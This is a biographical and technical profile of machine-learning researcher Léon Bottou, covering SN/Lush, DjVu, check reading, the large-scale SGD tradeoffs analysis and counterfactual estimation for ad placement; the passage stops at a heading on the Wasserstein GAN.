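# Léon Bottou: Career, Research and Views on AI

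## Education, employers and early work, 1984 to 2026

Léon Bottou (born 1965) is a French researcher in machine learning, the branch of computer science that fits programs to examples instead of writing their rules by hand. He says he is known for his work on large-scale learning with stochastic gradient algorithms, which adjust a model slightly after each randomly drawn example, and for DjVu, a format for compressing scanned documents. He spent most of his career in the research laboratories of AT&T, NEC, Microsoft and Facebook, and is now a visiting scholar at the Flatiron Institute in New York.

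In machine learning, a model is a function with adjustable numbers (parameters) that turns an input, such as an image, into a prediction. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple connected units, and its parameters are the strengths of the connections, called weights. A loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the average loss over a set of examples with known answers, called the training set. In *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (1998), LeCun, Bottou and colleagues wrote that performance on the training set is "of little interest" in practice. The error rate in use matters more, and engineers estimate it on a separate test set. They usually assume that training examples, test examples and later inputs all come independently from one probability distribution. Under this assumption, the gap between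 test error and training error shrinks roughly as k(h/P)^α, where P is the number of training examples, h measures the model's capacity to fit complicated patterns, k is a constant and α is between 0.5 and 1.

### Student years and the SN simulator

Bottou entered the École Polytechnique, an elite French engineering school, with the class of 1984 and, according to his *Biography*, received his diploma in 1987. In 1988 he earned a degree in mathematics and computer science from the École Normale Supérieure and a research master's in computer science. In *From the Frontline of the Research on Machine Learning in the US*, a 2019 interview with his former employer NEC, he recalled reading a paper on neural networks at the Polytechnique and trying the method on the school's computer. When it worked, he told his mentor he wanted a doctorate in the subject. The mentor asked how anyone could earn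 a doctorate "in a discipline that does not exist". Bottou thought the mentor was right but continued anyway.

He began his doctorate in 1988 under Françoise Fogelman-Soulié and received it from Université Paris-Sud in 1991. His first paper on "connectionism", as the field was then called, was *Reconnaissance de la parole par reseaux connexionnistes* (1988), about recognizing isolated spoken words. His time-delay neural network, which applied the same weights at successive moments of a sound, roughly matched the best existing method at LIMSI, a French speech laboratory. He ran some of the experiments on a workstation in Geoffrey Hinton's laboratory in Toronto, where he spent part of that summer. At the time, Alexander Waibel's group had a supercomputer but was recognizing only the consonants B, D and G. Bottou attributes the difference to updating the weights by stochastic gradient descent,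 which his slower machines had more or less forced him to use.

The thesis, *Une Approche théorique de l'Apprentissage Connexionniste* (1991), is largely theoretical. Bottou treated the training of a neural network as a case of stochastic approximation, a family of procedures that use noisy measurements to approach a solution. This allowed a single proof of convergence to cover many types of network. He then studied the results with Vladimir Vapnik's statistical theory, which bounds how much worse a model can do on new data than on its training data. In *Neural Networks as Statistical Learning Systems*, Bottou calls this one of the first interpretations of neural networks as statistical learning machines, and credits earlier conceptual work by Vapnik and Yakov Tsypkin. The later chapters return to speech and to systems that chain a neural network to other components. Bottou proposed training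 all the components together on one loss, and found that the obvious way of doing this had a flaw, now known as the label-bias problem, which took three more years to solve.

By then he had also written the software he would use for the next fifteen years. He met Yann LeCun (spelled Le Cun in older papers), the French researcher who later founded Facebook's AI laboratory, and in 1987 the two wrote SN, a neural network simulator. They described it the following year in a French conference paper, which Alfredo Canziani translated into English as *SN* (2024). The paper explains the design. A simulator's main algorithm often fits in a few lines, and most of the work is describing the network, watching it train and changing the experiment. Bottou and LeCun therefore gave the user a small interpreter for Lisp, a very flexible programming language, and wrote the heavy arithmetic in C. Nearly all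 the computing time is spent on the connections, in summing inputs, passing errors back and changing weights. Lisp handled only what happened once per iteration, so its slowness added little to the running time, and on a test network SN ran slightly faster than a simulator written in Pascal.

One Lisp call could build a network with 400 inputs, 50 hidden units and 76 outputs. In the paper's much smaller worked example, a network learns to reproduce four patterns of four bits each after passing them through a layer of two units, so it must find a two-bit code for them. This took about ten seconds on an Apollo workstation. Users could also make several connections share one weight. Convolutional networks use this technique to apply the same small filters across an image, and researchers at AT&T built LeNet, a famous early convolutional network, in SN. They also used SN for some of the first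 support vector machines (Vapnik's method of classification).

SN's last descendant is Lush, which Bottou, LeCun and Jie Huang Fu assembled at NEC in 2002 from pieces that AT&T and Bottou's own company had released as free software. Lush does not support graphics processors, the chips that now train most neural networks, and Bottou concedes that this makes it less relevant today. Libraries such as PyTorch still divide the work as Lush did, with Python in place of Lisp.

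### Local learning and Neuristique

Bottou recalls in *Neuristique s.a* that a dozen friends founded the company, Neuristique, in 1988 (his slides give 1989), with a mission statement that included artificial brains and space exploration. Its product was SN, which it sold for about $10,000 a license to corporate laboratories, including those of Dassault, Intel and Sony.

Bottou was not there full time at first. After the doctorate he spent 1991 and 1992 at AT&T Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, where he worked with Vapnik on local learning. An ordinary model has one set of parameters for every input it will ever meet. A local method waits for the query, picks out the K training examples nearest to it, fits a simple model to those alone, answers, and throws the model away. Bottou's slides, *The Story of TL/Prevision*, give the version for predicting a number. For a query x, the program chooses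 the weights w that minimize

Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² + λ‖w‖²

where the sum runs over the K neighbors, xᵢ and yᵢ are the inputs and answer of each, and λ penalizes large weights. With few neighbors the estimate becomes unstable, so a small K calls for a larger λ. A whole set of straight-line fits, each valid in its own neighborhood, can follow a curve that no single line could.

The theory guides the choice of K and λ. A small neighborhood tracks the data closely but provides few examples to learn from. Enlarging it adds stability but applies one simple rule to dissimilar cases. Bottou and Vapnik (1992) argued that neither the classic nearest-neighbor rule, which copies the answers of the closest examples, nor a fully global classifier strikes the best balance. Their method had a 3.3% error rate on a benchmark of handwritten digits from the US mail, lower than any earlier system at the laboratory.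 Three months later Patrice Simard, a colleague, reached 2.5% with another technique. In *Locally Regularized Learning Systems*, Bottou admits that his algorithm "was quite slow", since it has to search and fit afresh for each query.

He returned to France in 1992 as Neuristique's chairman and turned the idea into a product. TL/Prevision drew data from a company's databases, compared models with different K, λ and measures of distance, and kept the best one. Bottou based his case for a market on a lecture about toll bridges. Once a bridge is built, an extra car costs almost nothing, but a toll that low never pays for the bridge, so the owner needs to know what different drivers would pay. Airlines and telephone companies have the same problem, which gives them all a reason to buy predictions. By the company's own figures, the program forecast traffic on French motorways with about 30% less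 error than conventional methods and a third as many large errors.

It did not sell well. Neuristique had 12 associates, 11 of them on the board, and every decision required consensus among the active founders. Bottou's list of mistakes includes secrecy, inexperience and "too much focus on the machine learning challenge". His entry for 1995 begins "Revise goals in life", and that year he returned to AT&T. He left Neuristique in 2000, and the company closed in 2003, still solvent.

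### Reading checks

Back at AT&T, Bottou joined LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Patrick Haffner on a machine for reading the amounts on bank checks. By the banks' threshold, such a machine would pay for itself if it read half the checks with under 1% error and left the rest to human operators. Recognizing a clean, isolated digit was by then relatively easy. But a check also has a date, a check number and perhaps the words "not to exceed" with a sum, and it is hard to tell which string is the amount without reading them all. Handwritten digits also touch, and the right half of a badly cut 4 looks like a 1. If a program makes these decisions one at a time, its early mistakes carry through to the final reading.

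The 1998 design delays the decisions by having each stage pass the next a graph, which is a network of points joined by arrows. Each arrow carries a penalty, and each path from start to finish is one possible reading of the check. The lower the path's total penalty, the more plausible the reading.

A field locator first marks the rectangles that might contain the amount and assigns them penalties based on features such as position and shape. A segmenter then cuts each rectangle into pieces of ink. It drops lines from the top of the image; a line that hits ink follows the contour, and where it gets stuck it cuts straight down, which separates touching zeros. The segmenter adds an arrow for every plausible grouping of pieces, so two neighboring pieces appear both as two characters and as one. LeNet-5, a convolutional network, scores each of these candidates against 95 printable characters and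 a "rubbish" class, which turns every arrow into 96. The next stage compares the result with a grammar of well-formed amounts and keeps only the paths that match it. Finally, the Viterbi algorithm finds the path with the lowest total penalty, without listing all the paths, by keeping only the lowest-penalty route to each point. If the winning amount does not stand out clearly enough from the alternatives, the machine rejects the check and a person reads it.

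All the penalties come from smooth functions of adjustable parameters, so a program can work out how a small change to any parameter, in nearly any stage, would affect the final answer. That makes it possible to train the whole chain at once, from images of checks labeled only with the right amount. If each path has the score exp(−penalty), the loss for one check is

loss = −log (total score of the paths that give the right amount / total score of all paths)

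and training raises the share of the score that goes to the right amount.

Training the stages together avoids two drawbacks of training them separately. The first is that someone would have to label thousands of badly cut fragments by hand, and it is unclear what the right label for half an 8 would be. The second is the label-bias problem from Bottou's thesis, which Bottou and Le Cun explain with this same machine in *Graph Transformer Networks for Image Recognition* (2005). If the character reader must output probabilities that add up to one, it has to divide them among the characters even when the fragment is not a character, and the later stages get no signal that the cut was wrong. In the graph system, the scores don't have to add up to a fixed total until the very end, so a bad fragment can score badly on every character.

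The best evidence that joint training helps comes from a related system for reading words written with an electronic pen. LeCun and colleagues first trained its network on about 100,000 separate characters, then the whole system on 3,500 words. On 881 test words, the second stage cut the error rate from 22.5% to 17% without a dictionary, and from 4.6% to 3.2% with a 25,461-word dictionary. In a variant that scanned each word without cutting it up, the error rate fell from 38% to 26%. Some of the gain may come just from the extra 3,500 words, but drops of a quarter to a third are large for so little added data.

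On 646 machine-printed business checks, the new system read 82% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 17%. Its predecessor read 68% correctly, got 1% wrong and rejected 31%. LeCun and colleagues wrote that joint training played only a minor part in this improvement. They had a few thousand images of checks, enough to tune the last layer of the network and a few scaling factors, and they took the settings of the locator and segmenter from an older machine. They attributed the improvement to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that let engineers easily test and adjust their rules of thumb.

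NCR, a maker of bank machines, put the check reader into service in June 1996. In *Graph Transducer Networks explained*, Bottou says it read about a billion checks a year for more than a decade. He puts its share of all US checks at about 10%; other estimates go up to 20%.

### Compressing scanned pages

DjVu, his other large project at AT&T, also depends on separating ink from paper. A magazine page scanned in color at 300 dots per inch takes up 25 megabytes, more than an average computer of 1998 could comfortably hold in memory. JPEG, the usual format for photographs, reduced that to around 500 kilobytes, which still took more than a minute to download on a 56K modem. JPEG is poorly suited to printed pages because it works best on smooth images with few edges.

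Bottou, Haffner and colleagues (1998), in *High Quality Document Image Compression with DjVu*, therefore split the page into ink and background. The compressor finds the two dominant colors in each small block and keeps the choice of which one is ink consistent across neighboring blocks. A later filter, which Haffner, Bottou and colleagues describe in *DjVu* (1999), estimates how many bits each blob of supposed ink would take to store as text and as background, and chooses whichever takes fewer. This produces three images. A full-resolution black-and-white mask records where the ink is, a very coarse image records its color, and a third, at about 100 dots per inch, holds the paper and the photographs. To redraw a pixel, the viewer takes the color from the ink image if the mask marks that pixel as ink, and from the background image otherwise.

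The compressor can then use a method suited to each part. Letters recur, so it stores the mask as only a dictionary of shapes and a list of where each one occurs. It compresses the background with wavelets, which build up a picture from coarse to fine, and uses almost no data for the areas hidden under text.

A typical color page shrank to between 40 and 60 kilobytes, a fifth to a tenth of the size of a JPEG that the developers judged to be of similar quality. In *DjVu*, LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) report a demonstration over a 56K modem in which the text appeared after 3.1 seconds and the finished page after 9.4. The comparison for black-and-white pages depends less on visual judgment. Ten standard sample pages took 268 kilobytes in DjVu, 498 in Adobe's PDF and 1,056 in the fax format G4. Haffner and colleagues also report that the method can make mistakes, such as putting the eyes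 or eyebrows of a portrait in the text layer. When they ran commercial text recognition on scanned journal pages, compression raised the share of misread words from about 1% to 1.5%.

Readers originally opened DjVu files through a browser plug-in. Modern browsers no longer accept such plug-ins, so the format now needs a separate viewer.

### NEC, Microsoft, Facebook and the Flatiron Institute

In 2002 Bottou moved to NEC's American laboratory in Princeton, where his colleagues included Vapnik, LeCun, Jason Weston and Ronan Collobert. His work there on learning from very large datasets later won him the Test of Time award from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and contributed to his Lagrange Prize in optimization. In 2007 he won a Blavatnik Award for Young Scientists for DjVu and for his research on stochastic gradient algorithms. The Blavatnik Awards' profile, *Léon Bottou*,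 quotes a working rule he learned from Larry Jackel at Bell Labs: "Find the most difficult problem you can solve today and push the boundary." He said in the profile that his long-term aim was to understand how to build machines with human-level intelligence, and that this would take conceptual advances he could not foresee.

He left NEC in 2010. In the 2019 interview, he praised the company for funding research through a financially difficult period. He said he left because he hoped to return to France eventually, several colleagues had left or retired, and the department was moving toward applied work. He found that shift understandable for a business, but he also wanted to do fundamental research.

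NEC also recorded his case for open research. He argued that nobody owns mathematics and that many people think nobody should own software algorithms either. Companies want to secure the rights to AI research because their resources made it possible, but he thought past experience showed that this slows progress and sometimes ends the research. He offered no examples, and he was speaking as an employee of Facebook, whose openness he welcomed. His own career gives his argument some support, since he counted secrecy among the reasons TL/Prevision failed, and SN outlived Neuristique because its owners gave the code away. The check reader fits the argument a little less neatly, because NCR sold it commercially while its inventors published the method.

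Bottou stayed in the United States, working at Microsoft from 2010 to February 2015, partly on ad placement. In March 2015 he joined Facebook AI Research (FAIR) in New York, where his collaborators included Martin Arjovsky. He left in February 2026 for the Flatiron Institute, the Simons Foundation's center for computational science. He has also served on the editorial boards of the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* and *Pattern Recognition Letters*, and on the board of the foundation that runs NeurIPS. He edited the conference's 2013 proceedings with Burges and three other colleagues.

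## Why small random steps train large models best

In 1988 Bottou used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) largely because his computers were too slow for anything else. Nearly twenty years later he and Olivier Bousquet, a researcher at Google in Zurich, gave a mathematical reason for using it on fast computers too, whenever there is more data than the computer has time to process.

### The method and where it came from

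Let w stand for a model's parameters and n for the number of training examples. The gradient of a loss, written ∇, lists how steeply the loss rises as each parameter increases, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. Batch gradient descent works out the gradient for every example, averages the results and takes one step:

w ← w − η · (1/n) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

Here ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on example i, the sum runs over all n examples, and η sets the size of the step. SGD draws one example i at random and takes a step at once:

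w ← w − ηₜ ∇ℓᵢ(w)

The step size ηₜ usually shrinks as the number of steps t grows. With a million examples, SGD takes about a million steps in the time batch gradient descent takes one. Many of those steps go partly the wrong way because a single example gives a poor estimate of the average gradient, but on average the steps lead downhill.

Bottou's review with Frank Curtis and Jorge Nocedal, *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2018), illustrates SGD's advantage with a training set made of ten copies of a smaller one. Batch descent does ten times the work to compute the same step. SGD is unaffected, because it still draws each distinct example with the same probability. Real datasets seldom contain exact copies, but large ones contain many near-duplicates.

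The review also explains SGD's main weakness. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and each example's loss is a bowl-shaped curve with its lowest point somewhere between −1 and 1. If w starts far to the left of this range, every example produces a step to the right. Once w is inside the range, some examples produce steps to the left and others to the right, so the steps begin to cancel. SGD therefore tends to improve quickly during the first pass or two through the data and then slow down sharply.

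Stochastic gradient descent predates Bottou's work and goes back to a 1951 paper by Robbins and Monro. *A Stochastic Approximation Method* considers an experimenter who can set a level x, observes a noisy response, and wants to find the level at which the average response equals some target. Robbins and Monro adjusted x after each trial in proportion to how far the response had missed the target, with smaller and smaller corrections, and proved that x approaches the right level. In model training, the response is the gradient of the error, and the target is zero because the gradient is zero where the error is lowest. Bottou's slides *Large Scale Machine Learning with Stochastic Gradient Descent* show that several learning rules have the same form, including the perceptron of 1957 and Adaline, a simple linear classifier of 1960.

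### Out of favor

Researchers who trained neural networks in the 1990s routinely used SGD, but by the early 2000s most of the field had moved to Vapnik's support vector machines. Training a support vector machine is a convex optimization problem, so a solver cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the best solution. In a 2018 interview with Facebook, Bottou said that researchers liked the mathematical clarity of such methods, and that very few knew how well SGD could learn.

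SGD also had a bad reputation. In the notes to his code, *Stochastic Gradient Descent (v.2)*, Bottou lists worries about choosing the step size and about the method's association with neural networks, which are hard to train. He adds that SGD is hard to debug because a buggy program often still learns something, so the experimenter sees mediocre results and blames the algorithm.

The usual solvers for support vector machines relied on quadratic programming, whose running time grows at least with the square of the number of examples. Ukhanova (2018) points out in *The NeurIPS 2018 Test of Time Award* that doubling the training set therefore makes training take at least four times as long. Meanwhile, datasets were growing faster than computing power. The simplest remedy was to throw away examples at random, but there was no theory for predicting how much accuracy would be lost. Vapnik's theory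 did not account for computing time. Leslie Valiant's theory of learnability excluded algorithms whose running time grows exponentially, but many of the algorithms it allowed were already too slow for large datasets.

### Three sources of error

Bousquet and Bottou began work on the question in 2003, when Bousquet belonged to a laboratory of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, according to the institute's *Empirical Inference Award* (2018). They presented their answer in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning* at NIPS in 2007.

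Let E(f) be the average loss of a model f on new data. Bottou and Bousquet compare four models. The best conceivable one is f\*. The engineer has to choose some limited family of models, such as all straight lines, and the best member of that family is g. The member with the lowest loss on the training set is h. Finally, m is the model that the training program actually returns when it stops. The excess error of m then splits into three parts:

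E(m) − E(f\*) = [E(g) − E(f\*)] + [E(h) − E(g)] + [E(m) − E(h)]

The first bracket is the approximation error, which comes from choosing the model from a limited family. A straight line cannot follow a curve, however many examples there are. The second is the estimation error, which arises because a finite sample represents the data imperfectly, so the model that fits the sample best is not quite the best in the family. The last is the optimization error, which comes from stopping before the training loss reaches its minimum.

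Statistical theory had long dealt with the approximation and estimation errors. A richer family of functions reduces the approximation error but raises the estimation error, which more examples bring back down. Bottou and Bousquet added the optimization error and a time limit. They call a problem small-scale if the main constraint is the number of examples. The computer can then run until the optimization error is negligible, so the choice of algorithm hardly affects the final accuracy. A problem is large-scale if the main constraint is computing time. Improving the fit to examples already seen then leaves less time for new ones. By this definition, a problem with a million examples is small-scale if the computer can use them all and make the optimization error negligible in the time allowed.

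The training loss is only an estimate of the loss on new data, so minimizing it to ten decimal places makes little sense when the estimate is off in the second.

### How long each algorithm takes

Bottou and Bousquet then worked out how the training time of four algorithms grows as the demands on them rise. The four are batch descent, SGD and a "second-order" version of each, which multiplies each gradient by a matrix that corrects for the curvature of the loss surface. Bottou and Bousquet generously assumed that the right matrix is known in advance. All entries leave out constant factors.

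| Algorithm | Time for one step | Time to come within ρ of the lowest training loss | Time to reach excess error ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Batch gradient descent | nd | ndκ log(1/ρ) | (d²κ / ε^(1/α)) log²(1/ε) |
| Second-order batch descent | d² + nd | (d² + nd) log log(1/ρ) | (d² / ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε) log log(1/ε) |
| SGD | d | dνκ² / ρ | dνκ² / ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | d²ν / ρ | d²ν / ε |

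The number of examples is n and the number of parameters is d. The condition number κ is the ratio of the steepest curvature at the bottom of the bowl to the shallowest, so it is 1 for a round bowl and large for a long, narrow valley. The constant ν reflects how much the gradients vary between examples, relative to the curvature. The exponent α, between 1/2 and 1, describes how fast the estimation error falls as examples are added, with 1 being the fastest. In the last column, ε is the error on new data above the lowest error that any model in the chosen family can reach.

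To reach an error of ε, training needs a precision ρ of about ε and a number of examples n that grows like (d / ε^(1/α)) log(1/ε). Substituting these into the third column gives the fourth. Batch descent becomes much slower because each step has to visit all the extra examples. SGD's formula doesn't contain n, so the only change is that ε replaces ρ.

If the target error falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, SGD takes ten times as long. If α is 1, batch descent needs 15 times as many examples (10 for the factor 1/ε and 1.5 for the logarithm) and 1.5 times as many passes through them, so it takes 22.5 times as long. If α is 1/2, it needs 150 times as many examples and takes 225 times as long. The second-order batch method does slightly better, taking about 19 times as long if α is 1 and 190 times as long if α is 1/2.

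Now suppose the dataset is fixed and the goal is to make the gap ρ in the training loss ten times smaller. Batch descent needs only 1.5 times as long, but SGD still needs ten times as long. SGD is therefore the worst optimizer of those compared, or close to it. Bottou writes in his slides that "SGD is a poor optimization algorithm" but a good learning algorithm for large problems.

The size of the advantage depends on α. In the case most favorable to batch descent, the two methods differ only by slowly growing logarithmic factors. The constants also matter. SGD's formula contains κ² where batch descent's contains κ, so a narrow valley slows SGD more, but batch descent's formula contains d² where SGD's contains d. Both formulas are upper bounds that hold as the problem becomes very large, so they don't determine which algorithm will do better on a particular dataset. The 2018 review by Bottou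 and colleagues mentions another result in SGD's favor. For bowl-shaped losses with enough curvature everywhere, no algorithm that uses only k noisy gradients can guarantee an error smaller than roughly 1/k, and SGD matches this limit up to a constant.

### The news-article test

The 2007 paper contained no experiments, but Bottou and Bousquet reported several in a later book chapter, *The Tradeoffs of Large-Scale Learning*. The best known uses RCV1, a collection of Reuters news stories. They trained a linear classifier to predict whether a story belongs to one particular category, using 47,152 features based on the words in the story. To get more training data, they swapped the official training and test sets, which gave them 781,265 stories for training and 23,149 for testing. They tried both the hinge loss, which is the usual one for support vector machines, and the logistic loss, a smooth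 alternative.

| Loss | Solver | Training time | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hinge | SVMLight | 23,642 seconds | 6.02% |
| Hinge | SVMPerf | 66 seconds | 6.03% |
| Hinge | SGD | 1.4 seconds | 6.02% |
| Logistic | TRON, looser stopping rule | 30 seconds | 5.68% |
| Logistic | TRON, stricter stopping rule | 44 seconds | 5.70% |
| Logistic | SGD | 2.3 seconds | 5.66% |

SGD took 1.4 seconds to reach a test error that SVMLight, a standard program, needed more than six and a half hours to match. The runs with TRON, a sophisticated second-order solver, fit the theory well. TRON could compute the minimum training loss to ten digits in under a minute, and SGD never came near that precision. But the loss on test stories stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD.

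Another experiment tested the old practice of discarding data. Given one second, a batch method called conjugate gradients did much better on a random 30,000 stories than on the full set, which it couldn't get through in that time. SGD on the full set reached the same test performance even faster, without anyone having to guess the right subset size. On a harder task, dividing sentences into phrases with a model of about 1.7 million parameters, SGD took 568 seconds and the standard program took 4,335, with practically the same accuracy.

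Later benchmarks in Bottou's code notes show a smaller lead for SGD. On the RCV1 task, a newer solver called stochastic dual coordinate ascent (SDCA) took 2.5 seconds, while SGD took less than one on a somewhat faster machine than before. On another dataset, Alpha, plain SGD took 51 seconds and got 21.95% of the test cases wrong, while SDCA took 19 seconds and got 21.86% wrong. A variant of SGD that averages the parameters over many steps matched SDCA's error in 4 seconds. So part of the huge gap in the table came from the solvers of the time. SDCA's results hardly support batch methods, however, because it also makes quick updates based on one randomly chosen example at a time.

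SGD's speed also depends on its step size. When Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal compared SGD with a batch method on RCV1 for their review, they had to run SGD repeatedly to find a good step size.

Bottou had put his code online in August 2007, and that year's NIPS conference also invited him to give a tutorial on large-scale learning. He spent much of it on the analysis and on demonstrations in which a very simple SGD program beat elaborate competitors. Some listeners downloaded the program and reproduced his results while he was still speaking, which he told Facebook "made an impression".

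### Neural networks and the limits of the theory

The analysis assumes that the loss is convex and that the model is linear in its parameters. Neural networks satisfy neither condition, so the 2007 formulas do not apply to them. Their loss surfaces can have many hollows and flat stretches. For such surfaces, the 2018 review proves a weaker result, that the gradient tends toward zero on average if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate and some smoothness conditions hold. SGD therefore ends up on nearly level ground, which may not be near the lowest point. Bottou and his co-authors called it "remarkable" that anyone can do anything useful with models so large and so far from convex.

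In practice, SGD does better than the theory suggests. Bottou told Facebook that he and Bousquet knew of other effects that favored SGD but left them out because the ones they included already made the point simply. Other researchers later found that the omitted effects make a real difference. Ukhanova singles out SGD's role in how well deep networks handle new data. Experiments had shown this role repeatedly, but researchers still understood it poorly in 2018.

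The review, which Bottou and colleagues published in *SIAM Review*, is as much about replacing SGD as about defending it. They wrote that its status as the ideal method for large problems was "far from settled". One difficulty is that every step changes parameters that all the computers need, so it is hard to divide the work among many machines. The common solution is the mini-batch, a small random group S of examples whose gradients the program averages before each step:

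w ← w − (ηₜ/|S|) Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), with the sum over the examples in S

The machines can compute these gradients in parallel, and averaging them reduces the noise. Ukhanova gives 10 to 100 examples as a typical mini-batch size in 2018. The review groups further improvements by the problem they address. Some reduce noise, for example by enlarging the mini-batch during training or reusing stored gradients. Others correct for curvature, as the second-order algorithms in the 2007 table do, but with approximations that need less computation. A full curvature matrix for a model with d parameters has d² entries, which is a trillion for a model with a million parameters.

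NeurIPS gave the 2007 paper its Test of Time award in 2018. Bottou said that researchers had once dismissed SGD and its variants in advance, but by then thought of them first, "although this is not always the best thing to do". The review won the 2021 Lagrange Prize in Continuous Optimization, which is awarded every three years for work from the preceding six years. It had been cited more than 1,500 times, according to Northwestern University's *Jorge Nocedal Selected for Lagrange Prize* (2021). The next Lagrange Prize, in 2024, went to Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels, also for research on stochastic gradient methods.

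### What trains large models now

Engineers still train large language models with gradients from random batches, but they rarely use the plain formula. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes AdamW as the unchallenged default for nearly a decade. AdamW keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of its square. It bases each step on the first average divided by the square root of the second, so parameters with usually large gradients don't take correspondingly large steps. It also separately pulls the parameters slightly toward zero.

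AdamW treats the entries in a matrix of connection strengths as unrelated numbers, while its main challenger, Muon, treats the matrix as a whole. Muon averages recent gradients and then evens out the result so that a few directions don't dominate the update. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), Muon trains models with billions of parameters at roughly twice AdamW's compute efficiency.

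Recent large models mix the two. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports using Muon for most of the network and AdamW for a few parts, such as the tables that turn words into numbers and the layer that makes the final prediction. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the company stopped using AdamW for those tables and that layer. This version had large new lookup tables, and storing AdamW's running averages for them would have taken too much memory. A simpler rule that stores only one average per parameter also gave better results.

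DeepSeek's engineers describe Muon as gradient descent with a corrective matrix, which makes it loosely related to the second-order methods in Bottou and Bousquet's table. In that table, correcting for curvature improves the constants but does not change how SGD's time grows as the target error shrinks. A twofold saving would also be an improvement in the constants, though the comparison is loose because the table assumes convexity.

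The new methods also differ in a way the 2007 framework does not cover, because a neural network's optimizer affects which solution training finds as well as how quickly. On a convex problem with one minimum, every optimizer heads for the same solution, and only the speed differs. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) reports that a model trained with Adam, AdamW's close predecessor, adapts worse to new data if the engineer switches to Muon, and vice versa. The study links this to the different kinds of solution the two methods tend to reach, and finds that the mismatch shrinks when the engineer limits how much the new training can change the model. Plain SGD has its own biases, including a tendency to discard features that look redundant, which Bottou later studied.

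## Causation, invariance and the limits of prediction

The mathematics behind SGD assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. In his 2019 interview with NEC, Bottou gave an example of a problem this assumption can hide. A couple of years earlier, he and a colleague had worked on a system to recognize whether a person in a photograph was making a phone call. It did well on test images, but then they noticed that it reported a call whenever a phone was close to the person, even if the phone was lying on a desk.

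Bottou said the system was statistically right. Most Internet photographs of a person near a phone show the person on a call, probably because a call makes a better picture. The test images had the same bias as the training images, so the test could not reveal that the system had "missed the point of what it means to give a phone call".

The nearness of a phone is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but fails when circumstances change. A security camera that relied on this pattern in an office, where every desk has a phone, would produce many false reports. The difference between the Internet photographs and the office images is a distribution shift. Bottou attributes many such failures to an inability to model the chain of causes and effects.

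### Estimating what would have happened

Bottou had already studied causation at Microsoft. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), which he wrote with Jonas Peters and other colleagues, examined how the search engine Bing placed advertisements. For each search, Bing ran an auction that scored each ad by multiplying the advertiser's bid by the estimated probability of a click. An ad needed a minimum score, called the reserve, to appear above the search results instead of in the sidebar.

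Engineers wanted to know how a change to this system would affect clicks and revenue. They could test it on a random share of users, but they first had to build it fully and then wait a couple of months. Records of past searches were already available but easy to misread. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with a medical study of kidney stones, in which open surgery succeeded in 78% of cases and a less invasive treatment in 83%. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive treatment had the higher overall success rate only because doctors had used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat.

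Bing's records had the same problem. Users clicked more often on the second ad when the top ad had a high estimated click rate. When the researchers split the pages by the second ad's own estimate, the relation reversed in both groups. The likely explanation is that some people search intending to buy, and they click more on every ad. Splitting the data again might reverse the result once more, since nobody can list all the hidden causes.

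Randomization avoids this problem. If the system makes part of each decision by chance, no hidden cause can influence that part, and engineers can use the records to estimate what a different policy would have achieved. Such an estimate is counterfactual, because it concerns an alternative that never happened. (Bottou later returned to imagined alternatives in his work on language models.) Suppose that on page i the system had information xᵢ, took action aᵢ and obtained the result yᵢ, such as a number of clicks or an amount of money. If P is the probability of the action under the old policy and P\* its probability under the new one, the estimated average result of the new policy is

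Y\* ≈ (1/n) Σ yᵢ · P\*(aᵢ | xᵢ) / P(aᵢ | xᵢ)

Actions that the new policy would take more often therefore count for more. In a hypothetical log of 1,000 pages, the system showed one ad with probability 0.8 and two ads with probability 0.2. The 800 pages with one ad received 40 clicks, and the 200 pages with two ads received 20, an average of 0.06 clicks per page. The new policy would show one ad with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.7. Each click on a one-ad page gets a weight of 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, and each click on a two-ad page gets a weight of 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The estimate for the new policy, made without running it, is (40 × 0.375 + 20 × 3.5)/1,000 = 0.085 clicks per page.

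The method fails if the new policy would take actions that the old one never took. The denominator is then zero, and the log contains no information about those actions. Rare actions also make the estimate unreliable. If the old policy had shown two ads on only one page in a thousand, that page would have a weight of 700, and a single click on it would add 0.7 to the estimated average.

Bottou and colleagues handled rare actions by discarding the pages with the largest weights and calculating how much error this could introduce. They ended up with two margins of error. One came from the limited number of pages and would shrink with more data of the same kind. The other came from actions that the old policy had hardly tried, and reducing it required more randomization.

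To test the method, they multiplied the reserves by a random number on 22 million result pages over five weeks. The average multiplier was 1, and 95% of the multipliers lay between 0.52 and 1.74. They used these records to estimate how many ads and clicks and how much revenue a page would have had with other reserves. They also ran a separate group of pages with reserves about 18% lower, and its results closely matched the estimates. The randomization slightly raised the number of ads above the results and made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

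They then used what they knew about causes to get useful estimates over a much wider range of reserves from the same data. Users see the ads but not the scores behind them, so two reserves that lead to the same ads must lead to the same clicks. They could therefore compare the probabilities of the displayed ads instead of the probabilities of the random multipliers.

The estimates leave out slower reactions. People can learn to ignore ads after seeing too many irrelevant ones, and advertisers may change their bids. The experiment assigned individual page views at random, without regard to who was searching, so neither the estimates nor the test group used to check them could capture these effects. The paper proposes a separate analysis for them, which covers only small changes to a system in equilibrium.

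### The Wasserstein GAN

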